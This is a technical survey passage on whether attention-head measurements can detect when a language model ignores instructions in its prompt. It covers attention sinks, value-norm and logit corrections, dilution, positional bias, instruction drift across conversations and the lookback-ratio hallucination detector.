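Changes in different heads can also cancel out in the average. Suppose ten heads use a ban on a word to suppress that word, while ten others copy the word from the ban and make it more likely. Both groups attend to the same few tokens. If the first group's attention mass on those tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.05 in a failure and the second group's rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the average over all heads does not change, so a detector based on it would miss both changes.

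Average attention to a constraint can even rise when the heads that enforce it have almost stopped attending to it. For example, if ten suppressing heads each lose 0.25 while 20 copying heads each gain 0.20, the average rises by about 0.0015. Jiang and colleagues found heads with opposing effects on false answers about images, so similar opposing groups are plausible for constraints, but nobody has shown that they explain the results for forbidden words.

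A change in the average is also not evidence that a few important heads have changed. The average would fall by the same 0.0024 if all 1,024 heads lost 0.0024 each, for example because the prompt had become longer. The average could therefore fall, rise or stay the same whether or not a small group of heads carries constraints.

None of these studies tested whether individual heads separate failures from successes. Doing so might show differences that are lost in the averages, but choosing the heads with the most attention may not be enough. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model with 448 heads, in which special marker tokens attend to the names attached to them. A head's attention to these names had a correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of masking that head, possibly because a head can attend strongly to a token and take very little from it, as happens with attention sinks.

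In the same model, attention indicated fairly well which layers mattered, although that result is based on fewer than 13 independent measurements. So averaging within a layer may remove some noise as well as some signal. A fair comparison would test selected heads and the overall average on the same held-out prompts, with the same definition of failure. The runs that produced the existing averages could provide the data, since averaging over heads requires each head's attention weights.

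## Why can a token receive high attention and still have little effect?

In most language models, the main attention sink is the first token of the prompt, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. A head may give this marker 80% of its attention and a constraint only 5%, yet the constraint can contribute more to the head's output.

### Why softmax creates sinks

A head that looks for earlier occurrences of the current word finds no match when the word is new, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. Spreading that weight over ordinary tokens would add a mixture of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream, so models learn to put it on a token whose value vector has a very small norm, which adds almost nothing.

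Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a head with a strong sink can stay nearly silent only if the sink's value vector is short. If the sink receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies:

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

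If a head gives the attention sink a weight of 0.95, its value vectors have length at most 2, and its output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.16.

The best evidence that the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks is that models trained without it did not develop them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for models with up to 1 billion parameters, in which each attention weight was calculated separately, without normalization. In a small model with ordinary softmax, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps.

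The rule doesn't explain how the first token attracts the weight. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in a 124-million-parameter model. Each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key changes that token's score by the same amount for every position that can attend to it. The first feed-forward layer turns the signal for position 1 into a few very large numbers, and the key matrices convert these into keys that match the query bias, so the first position gets a high score whatever the text.

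In the layers that Ran-Milo and colleagues examined, the first token received an average weight of 0.563. Setting the query bias to zero reduced this to 0.251, and replacing the signal for position 1 with the signal for position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Erasing the first token's identity left the weight at 0.561, so this sink depends almost entirely on position, not on which token is there. Other architectures lack one or another of these components and still develop sinks, so training can apparently produce a sink from different sets of components.

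### How strong sinks are, and how short their value vectors

The sink score of a head is the average weight that the tokens of a text give to the first token:

$$\text{sink score}(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. If the weights on the first token in a four-token text are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.8. The first weight is always 1.0 because the first token can attend only to itself.

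Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if its score exceeded 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99.0% of heads in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 98.9% in the chat version had a sink, which leaves only about ten heads without one in each version. Models of this size have several times that many retrieval heads, so most retrieval heads probably have sinks too, at least on short texts. A sink alone is therefore poor evidence that a head is useless.

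*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the value vector of the first token (the attention sink) with the median length in the same head. In five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. The paper describes the sink's vectors as 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones, although a ratio of 0.05 would make them 20 times shorter.

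Suppose a head gives the first token, an attention sink, a weight of 0.80 and a constraint a weight of 0.05. If their value norms are 0.1 and 2, the sink contributes at most $0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ in any direction, and the constraint contributes at most $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$. The sink receives 16 times as much attention, but its maximum contribution is slightly smaller.

The sink's value norm of 0.1 in this example is 0.05 times 2, which is the low end of the measured range. At the high end, its value norm would be 0.6 and its contribution 0.48, almost five times the constraint's. Mudarisov and colleagues also recorded which token had the largest product of weight and value norm at each position. In about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B, it was most often the first token. Sinks can therefore remain the largest contributors even after correcting for value norm.

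### Why length is not enough

The output matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so two value vectors of equal length can add vectors of very different lengths to the residual stream. Even a long vector has no direct effect on a word's logit if it is perpendicular to the direction the model uses to calculate that logit.

A sink's value vector has a characteristic direction as well as a short length. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the cosine between value vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. The median cosine between the sink and other tokens was about -0.1 to -0.2 in all five models. The median between pairs of ordinary tokens was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. A sink therefore seems to subtract slightly from what the other tokens contribute.

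An attention sink at the first token cannot encode a constraint from the prompt. That token attends only to itself, so its value vector is the same whatever text follows. Its contribution can differ between an answer that follows the constraint and one that violates it only if the attention weight on the token differs.

### Three corrections to constraint attention

The table applies three successive corrections to the example above. The head is about to influence whether the model writes "price". The remaining attention weight of 0.15 goes to an old email, treated as a single token with a value norm of 1. To keep the example simple, we assume the output matrix leaves lengths unchanged. The cosines with the direction for "price" are invented: -0.1 for the first token, -0.9 for the constraint and 0.5 for the email.

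| Measure | First token | Constraint | Old email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Weight after dropping the sink | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weight times value norm | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Contribution towards "price" | -0.008 | -0.090 | 0.075 |

By attention weight, the constraint is the least important of the three. By its contribution towards or against "price", it is the most important.

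#### Drop the sink and renormalize

The simplest correction ignores the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, showed what this removes. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is:

$$\text{output}_i \approx (1 - A_{i,\text{sink}})\; W_O \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

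The rescaled weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ determine the mixture of tokens that the head reads. The factor $1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}$ acts as a gate that scales the result the head writes.

Excluding the attention sink would help with Qi and colleagues' constraint measure and Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, because both would then compare only the tokens that might contain something useful. A strong sink can otherwise reduce either measure to zero even when a head reads the right tokens.

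But renormalizing also discards the gate. Suppose that in a failed answer the sink's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.98 and the constraint's falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The constraint's renormalized weight is 0.25 in both cases, although its contribution has fallen by 90%. A detector that used only renormalized weights would miss that the head had switched off, so it should also record the gate.

Averaging renormalized weights over heads has another problem: heads that write almost nothing count as much as active ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that a third of the heads in Mistral-7B account for half of the attention that does not go to sinks. Renormalizing each head would remove most of this difference.

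Dropping only the first token may not be enough either. The same paper describes the first few dozen tokens of a document as anchors, which receive attention without supplying content that the head needs. A constraint at the start of a prompt could therefore receive attention partly because of its position. Sinks can also form at punctuation marks and common words such as "and", some of which may be part of the constraint.

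Yet dropping every such token could remove the signal. Unlike the first token, a full stop after "do not mention the price" can attend to those words and collect information from them, so a head that later attends to the full stop may be picking up the constraint.

Some newer models need a different correction. Fu and colleagues explain that GPT-OSS includes an artificial sink with no value vector, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. In Qwen3-Next, a separate gate multiplies each head's output, so a head can give a constraint a weight of 0.5 and still contribute almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed. Raw attention to constraints in these models is therefore not directly comparable to that in Llama 3.

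#### Weight attention by value norm

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token contributes. Their measure includes the output matrix and, leaving out bias terms, is:

$$\|A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each token contributes in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads give large weights to a separator marker, but earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The new measurements showed that the marker contributed little. Its transformed value vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of -0.69 across heads and positions. For ordinary words, the correlation was only -0.06.

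In an average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22% of their mean. If current models are similar, this correction will greatly reduce the apparent importance of sinks but will usually change the comparison between ordinary words much less. It could make a weak signal about a constraint strong only if sinks were causing most of the noise.

Frequent words are a partial exception, because their transformed vectors were shorter. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75. This could affect Rana's comparison of attention to the forbidden word and to "Do not". Both words in "Do not" are very common, so weighting attention by vector length might make the phrase look even weaker relative to the forbidden word. Nobody appears to have tested this on constraints.

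Later researchers often leave out the output matrix and multiply the attention weight by the length of $v_j$ alone. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used this measure on the Chinchilla model to check whether heads were getting information from the tokens they attended to. It is easier to calculate, but it doesn't account for any stretching or shrinking by the output matrix.

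Adding vector lengths can also overstate the effect of a constraint that covers several tokens. If two of its tokens contribute vectors of length 0.06 in opposite directions, the lengths sum to 0.12 but the vectors sum to zero. It is safer to add the vectors before measuring the length.

#### Project the output onto the answer

The third correction measures how much each contribution raises or lowers the logit of a particular word. Logit-Contribution Scoring does this for retrieval, and Zeng used a similar calculation to compare conflicting instructions. Unlike weights and lengths, the result can be negative, which matters for a forbidden word because the constraint is supposed to lower that word's logit.

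*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that when GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with one of two names, some heads raised the score of the correct name and others lowered it. If some heads suppress a forbidden word while others copy it from the instruction that bans it, projection would give the two groups opposite signs, so a detector could track them separately.

Like Logit-Contribution Scoring, this correction requires choosing a word in advance and misses effects that pass through later layers. Zeng and colleagues also ignored layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream, and analysed only the first word of each reply. A constraint may matter hundreds of words into a reply, so a detector would have to repeat the calculation as the model writes.

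### Are heads with strong sinks idle?

If heads with high sink scores do nothing, a researcher looking for constraint heads could exclude them. The strongest evidence that they do nothing comes from Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They masked heads one at a time in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that masking those with high sink scores barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. *SinkRouter* (2026) offers a reason: heads that attend strongly to the first token write much smaller vectors to the residual stream.

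Sok and colleagues then removed many high-scoring heads together. The table shows scores before and after pruning at a ratio of 12.5%.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B before | Gemma-3-4B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 | 59.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.2 | 26.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |
| Summarizing long reports | 27.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 23.5 |

The heads are nearly idle on MMLU but not on the other tests. Sok and colleagues had also calculated the sink scores on MMLU, so they selected heads that were nearly idle on that test. The damage was larger in Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, where even the MMLU score fell from 65.3 to 52.4.

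MMLU is also a poor test of whether a head could carry a constraint, because the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues masked would also appear to have little effect by that standard.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared attention to the first token with other ways of finding idle heads. They chose heads separately for each input, because a head may be idle on one text and active on another. Across 14 models, choosing by first-token attention let them mask an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of normal. Using the best alternative for each model let them mask 12.2%. Picking the best of 11 alternatives favours the alternatives, but one of them, the length of a head's output vector relative to others in its layer, was among the three best methods in 13 of the 14 models.

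First-token attention also changed with the task. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the heads with the highest sink scores were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on a test of everyday physical reasoning. A researcher studying constraints should therefore measure sink scores on prompts with constraints.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) provide the strongest evidence against treating these heads as idle in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. They removed individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text, and tested whether the model described things that were in neither the video nor its soundtrack.

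| Head | Sink score | Change in overall score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +1.36% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +1.14% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | -1.76% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | -2.68% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | -3.91% |

Two heads with almost the same sink score, 0.76 and 0.75, had opposite effects, and the head with the highest score in the table was one of the more useful ones. These are only a few examples from a model with hundreds of heads, and some changes of this size could be chance, but they suggest that a sink score alone cannot identify heads that are safe to ignore.

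The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if a head can be inactive at most positions and active at a few. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.98 at 90% of positions and 0.02 at the rest has a sink score of about 0.88. A head that enforces "do not mention the price" might behave like this, staying inactive until a price becomes likely. Its average sink score would make it look inactive throughout, and masking it would change almost nothing on a test without prices. The useful measurement would be its gate just before the model could write the price.

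Sinks may also matter when the heads that use them have nothing relevant to attend to. Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sink's keys to zero, which removed most of the attention to it. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in another model. They take this as evidence that sinks carry useful information. However, accuracy could also fall if the sink carried no information, because heads that could no longer attend to it would have to attend to irrelevant tokens instead.

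Fesser and colleagues separated these possibilities in models that process images. For one group of sinks, setting the value vector to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to the sink disrupted the model. These sinks take up attention while adding little to the output. Sinks in another group had value vectors of normal length and added a similar vector at many positions. Removing that contribution affected the model. Both groups produce the same attention pattern, so a researcher has to examine the value vectors to tell them apart.

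The second group may matter less at the start of a text prompt. In these image models, a sink can collect information from the whole image, but the first token of a language model's prompt cannot attend to anything after it. A punctuation mark after a constraint can collect information from that constraint, so it is a more plausible place to look for a sink that passes an instruction on to the rest of the text.

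## How does the position of an instruction change the attention it receives?

A constraint can lose attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. As a context grows, each token shares a head's attention with more text (dilution). Models also tend to attend more to tokens near the beginning and end of a prompt, regardless of their content (positional bias). Both effects can cause errors in a detector that compares attention across prompts with different lengths or layouts.

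### Dilution

If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 20-token constraint receives 1% of it in a 2,000-token context and 0.1% in a 20,000-token one. More generally, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more tokens receives a share of $P/(P+t)$. When $t$ is much larger than $P$, this is close to $P/t$, so doubling the later text roughly halves the prompt's share.

Dilution also affects real heads, which attend unevenly. Suppose a head gives each token of a 20-token constraint a score 3.75 higher than every other token. The constraint receives an attention mass of 0.30 in a 2,000-token context but only 0.04 in a 20,000-token context. To keep the mass at 0.30 in the longer context, the head would have to raise its score advantage to about 6.06. Because attention weights depend on the exponential of the scores, each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by about 2.3, the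 natural logarithm of 10.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved a general limit on the attention mass that a set of tokens $C$ can receive:

$$\sum_{j \in C} A_{ij} \le \frac{|C|}{n}\, e^{\Delta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and $\Delta$ is the difference between its highest and lowest scores. If $\Delta$ is 2, a 20-token constraint in a 20,000-token context can receive at most 0.74% of the attention. However, the median difference in the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model was 17 to 18, so $e^{\Delta}$ was more than 20 million. With a difference that large, the limit doesn't restrict attention at realistic context lengths, and a trained head can still attend strongly to a constraint in a long context if it scores the constraint highly enough.

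### How quickly the effect of a prompt fades

Xiang measured how much of a prompt remains in the residual stream by giving a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text. Any difference between the residual streams at matching positions in that text must come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the distance from the prompt. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With an $\alpha$ of 0.65, a tenfold increase in distance reduces the difference to 22% of its previous size, compared with 10% under a simple $1/t$ law.

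Attention heads can still get information about the prompt after they stop attending to it directly, because later tokens can also carry that information. Xiang calls this relay.

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the score of almost every prompt token, where $q$ is the position of the attending token. This multiplies each boosted token's weight before normalization by $(q+1)/P$, which grows in proportion to the context length. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the results for trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means the boost made the model's predictions worse.

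| Boost | $\alpha$ in layer 6 | $\alpha$ in layer 11 | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Text just after the prompt | 0.34 | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt removed most of the fading. The control also slowed the fading, probably because the first tokens after a prompt already carry information about it. This is good evidence that dilution causes most of the fading in this model, but the model is about 50 times smaller than Llama-3-8B, and the experiment measured the residual stream, not whether the model obeyed the prompt.

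Attention weights are also not a reliable measure of what a model retains. After training, raw attention to the prompt no longer predicted how fast the prompt's effect faded, because attention sinks received much of the weight without carrying information specific to the prompt.

A model's own text can preserve an instruction after the instruction's effect on the residual stream has faded. In a smaller experiment, Xiang let models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in detail, phrasing or genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m (chance is 50%). Yet when the later text was held fixed, the effect of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the effect of changing a single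 word. Once a model has written a paragraph in French, it is likely to continue in French even if no head attends to "reply in French".

### Positional bias and how to subtract it

Positional bias favours some places in a context, unlike dilution, which affects the whole context. Models often answer questions less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) traced this effect to attention. They gave Vicuna-7B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and measured the average attention to each document just before the model answered.

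Attention was high for the first and last documents and low in the middle. The pattern remained after the researchers shuffled the documents, so it came from position rather than content. In 74% of the cases where the answer was in the middle and the model got it wrong, the document that most resembled the model's reply was in the half that received more attention.

To separate the two influences, Hsieh and colleagues modelled the attention to a document $d$ at position $k$ as a sum of relevance, positional bias and noise:

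$$\text{Attn}(d, k) = \text{rel}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

They checked this by moving pairs of documents. If the model is right, the difference in attention between two documents should stay the same when both are measured at a new position. The rank correlation between the differences at the old and new positions was 0.76, so the sum is a reasonable approximation.

The next step is to put a meaningless dummy document at position $k$ and measure its attention. Subtracting this from the real document's attention cancels the positional term:

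$$\text{Attn}(d, k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k) \approx \text{rel}(d) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy})$$

The dummy is the same at every position, so its relevance is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the first document receives an average attention of 0.007 and the tenth receives 0.004, while the dummy receives 0.006 in first place and 0.002 in tenth, subtracting the dummy's attention gives calibrated values of 0.001 and 0.002. The tenth document is therefore more relevant, although it receives less attention.

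When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, ranking them by raw attention put the right document in the top three in 20.5% of cases, close to the 15% expected by chance. Ranking by calibrated attention did so in 68.3%. Hsieh and colleagues also adjusted the models' attention to match the calibrated values. This raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points in two 7-billion-parameter models when the relevant document was in the middle. Both models are old, and newer ones may have a weaker positional bias.

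A researcher could calibrate attention to a constraint in the same way, by replacing the constraint with a neutral sentence of equal length and comparing the attention each receives. Across contexts of different lengths, the ratio of the two values would work better than their difference. If the constraint receives 0.004 and the neutral sentence 0.002, and a longer context halves both, the difference halves but the ratio stays at 2. A logarithmic version of Hsieh's model, which corresponds to taking ratios, had a correlation of 0.75 and fitted almost as well as the additive version.

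The same calculation would work for each head separately. Hsieh and colleagues averaged over all layers and heads, so their curve doesn't show whether the heads that carry instructions share the bias.

### Moving an instruction instead of a fact

Results for facts may not apply to instructions, and experiments that move an instruction have produced mixed results.

The clearest sign that models follow instructions less reliably in the middle of a context comes from older models. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) placed a user's preference at different points in a fixed 100-turn conversation. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku followed it much less often when it appeared around turn 50 than near the start or end. *MGAL* (2026), which tests models on filling gaps in long documents, found that performance improved as the instructions moved closer to the gap.

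Position made little difference over shorter distances. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that every function an agent writes must begin with a certain comment. The rule appeared at one of five places in a 250-line file that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read at the start of a session. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule at the top, 63% to 64% at the three middle positions and 61.8% at the bottom, and the differences were not statistically significant. A small effect is still possible, but compliance was not lowest in the middle. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of up to ten instructions and how often models followed it.

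McMillan also varied the length of the file, which tests dilution more directly. With the rule at the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file and 64.0% in a 500-line one. The data were about ten times as likely if length had no effect as if it had some effect. But the file was only part of what the agent read, so the total context grew much less than 20-fold.

Small changes of position within an instruction can matter more than moving the whole instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), nine models followed instructions about exact counts 18.2 percentage points less often when the wording placed the target later. Making the instruction longer reduced compliance by 6.7 points. Attention to a few distant tokens probably doesn't explain differences this large within one instruction. Some wordings may be harder to interpret.

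Moving an instruction often changes more than its position. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) found that models followed an instruction 26% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it in several places. A tool description has a different role from a user's message, and repetition adds tokens to attend to, so the gap is not due to position alone. The instruction's content also explained about four times as much of the variation as its location did.

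*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) avoids confusing an instruction's place in the conversation with its place in a message. At least 20% of the message's words come before each instruction and at least 20% come after it, so an instruction late in the conversation is not also at the very end of a message.

An early instruction also has more tokens after it than a late one, and the model can get the instruction's content from those tokens instead of the original words. Attention to the original words may therefore be a poorer guide to whether the model is using an early instruction.

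### Drift over a conversation

The system prompt stays at the start of a conversation, so each new reply is farther from it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether models stop following the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To measure compliance at a given round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question and checked the answer with a program.

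In 200 conversations with another chatbot, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never seen. It could only have picked up that behaviour from the other chatbot's messages, so part of the drift seems to come from imitating them.

Li, Liu and colleagues plotted one head's attention to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. Attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share going to a 100-token system prompt would instead fall smoothly during a reply, from 20% of a 500-token context to 12.5% after 300 more tokens. The researchers suggest that a model's own text stays within a narrow range of internal representations, while the other speaker's text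 widens that range and draws attention away from the system prompt.

The results show only that attention and compliance fell together, and the evidence for a link between them is weak. The attention data come from one of the 1,024 heads in one model, and the compliance data come from another model ten times as large.

Later work has found drift in newer models too, though it can be mild. Xiang ran eight-turn conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in which the system prompt required French but the user wrote in English. The share of French replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% in later turns, and in 78% of conversations the model replied in French throughout.

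McMillan found that each additional function an agent wrote in a coding session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. McMillan had not predicted this pattern but noticed it while analysing the data, and it varied greatly between tasks. In one task there was no steady decline. In another, compliance for one kind of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% late in the session, while compliance for page and layout files stayed high. Dilution alone would not explain that difference, because it would weaken the rule for every kind of file.

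*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline in performance over multi-turn conversations to a mixture of dilution, repeated errors and a shift of attention towards recent content. Its system stores lasting instructions separately and places them at the start of each new prompt. It also compresses the model's old replies and removes irrelevant turns. Scores rose by about one point on a ten-point scale, but because the system makes all these changes together, the gain doesn't show that attention to the instructions was the problem.

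### Which constraints do models forget?

Two studies seem to disagree about which instructions models forget. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models most often forgot constraints on the end of a reply, while bans were almost unaffected. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, concluded that bans fade over a conversation while requirements persist.

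Each of Mittal's prompts began with an IFEval prompt, such as a request for an essay with a constraint, and then asked the model to complete a second task as well. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, when the second task was a school mathematics problem.

| Constraint | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | -17 | -50 | -17 |
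| Reply in JSON | +6 | -17 | -50 |
| No commas | 0 | -11 | 0 |
| Forbidden words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase has to be retained for hundreds of tokens. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a ten-token constraint in a 100-token prompt would receive 10% of it at the start of the reply and 1.7% after 500 tokens. But this dilution would weaken a comma ban by the same amount, and each new token is another chance to break the ban, so if dilution were the main cause, the comma ban should fail too.

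The design suggests that a model may instead have remembered a constraint but applied it only to the first task. For example, it might end the essay with the required phrase and then solve the mathematics problem. The checking program would mark the phrase as missing because it was not at the end of the whole response. The same could happen with JSON. A comma ban is less affected because a short mathematical answer may contain no commas anyway. Each constraint type also had only six prompts, so a change of 17 points amounts to one prompt.

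Mittal found that compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a prominent heading and a final reminder. That prompt also left out the original IFEval task, so the model had one task instead of two. The simpler prompt may have contributed as much to the improvement as the reminder did.

Gamage studied conversations of up to 25 turns in which the model had to investigate a software fault. In the second turn, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something and five banned something. After a varying number of turns, the user asked for a long summary, and a program checked it against every rule. The table shows compliance with five of the rules in summaries requested at turn 5 and turn 25.

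| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Never write "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
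| End with a fixed tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |

The decline comes mainly from the ban on bullet points and from a second ban that clearly weakens only in Mistral. The models almost always follow the ban on "however", which matches Mittal's result for forbidden words. Among the requirements, Qwen follows the closing tag least reliably, which also resembles Mittal's result. The two studies therefore agree much more on individual constraints than on bans and requirements as categories.

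Compliance may depend more on how likely the task makes a violation than on whether the rule is a ban. A model writing a long technical summary is likely to use bullet points, but it can easily avoid the word "however". Gamage did not run the conversations without the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have complied by chance.

The model's earlier replies can also help preserve a requirement. If every reply so far contains the incident number, the model can copy it from them without attending to the rule. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, and a single violation leaves bullet points that the model can copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this copying from an effect of attention. Copying doesn't explain everything, since Qwen could also have copied its closing tag from any earlier reply that included it.

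Gamage nevertheless attributes the decline to attention dilution, but one of the paper's controls counts against this. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools made two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, break at least one rule more often. Replacing them with slightly longer descriptions of simple monitoring tools produced only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Uniform dilution depends on the number of tokens, not their content, so most of the effect must have another cause. The content of the cloud-computing descriptions may have drawn attention away from the rules or changed how the models approached the task.

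Both studies measured the models' behaviour. Mittal scored the responses of models on a hosted service, and Gamage states that the commercial services did not provide attention weights. Most of the models are also much larger than those in which researchers have studied individual heads.

Researchers could run a better test on an open-weight model that breaks the bullet-point rule. They could record each head's attention to the rule just before a bullet point becomes likely, at turn 5 and at turn 25, then repeat the run with the model's earlier replies edited to obey every rule. If compliance recovered while attention to the rule stayed low, the earlier replies would be the more important cause.

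## Can per-head attention detect answers that depart from the context?

Researchers have tested per-head detectors much more thoroughly on contextual hallucinations than on ignored constraints. A contextual hallucination is a claim that the text in the model's prompt doesn't support. For example, a model summarizing a manual might write that the battery lasts ten hours when the manual gives eight. In both kinds of failure, the model doesn't use information it needed from the prompt.

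### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a hallucinating model attends less to the context and more to what it has already written. Just before the model writes token $t$, they calculate a lookback ratio for each head $h$:

$$\text{LR}_t^{(h)} = \frac{\bar{A}_t^{(h)}(\text{context})}{\bar{A}_t^{(h)}(\text{context}) + \bar{A}_t^{(h)}(\text{new})}$$

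The two terms are the head's average attention weight per token, first over the prompt and then over the tokens generated so far. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, the answer has 20 so far, and a head gives 0.75 of its attention to the prompt and 0.25 to the answer. The averages are 0.0015 and 0.0125, so the ratio is 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0125), or about 0.11. A head that attended equally to every token would have a ratio of 0.5 at any length.

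The ratio has two weaknesses. It depends on the answer's length, since the same split after 100 generated tokens would give a ratio of 0.375. It also counts the attention sink at the first token as part of the context. A head that gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink and 0.05 to the answer's first 20 tokens has a ratio of 0.43, although it retrieves nothing from the prompt.

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and used the averages as the features of a linear classifier:

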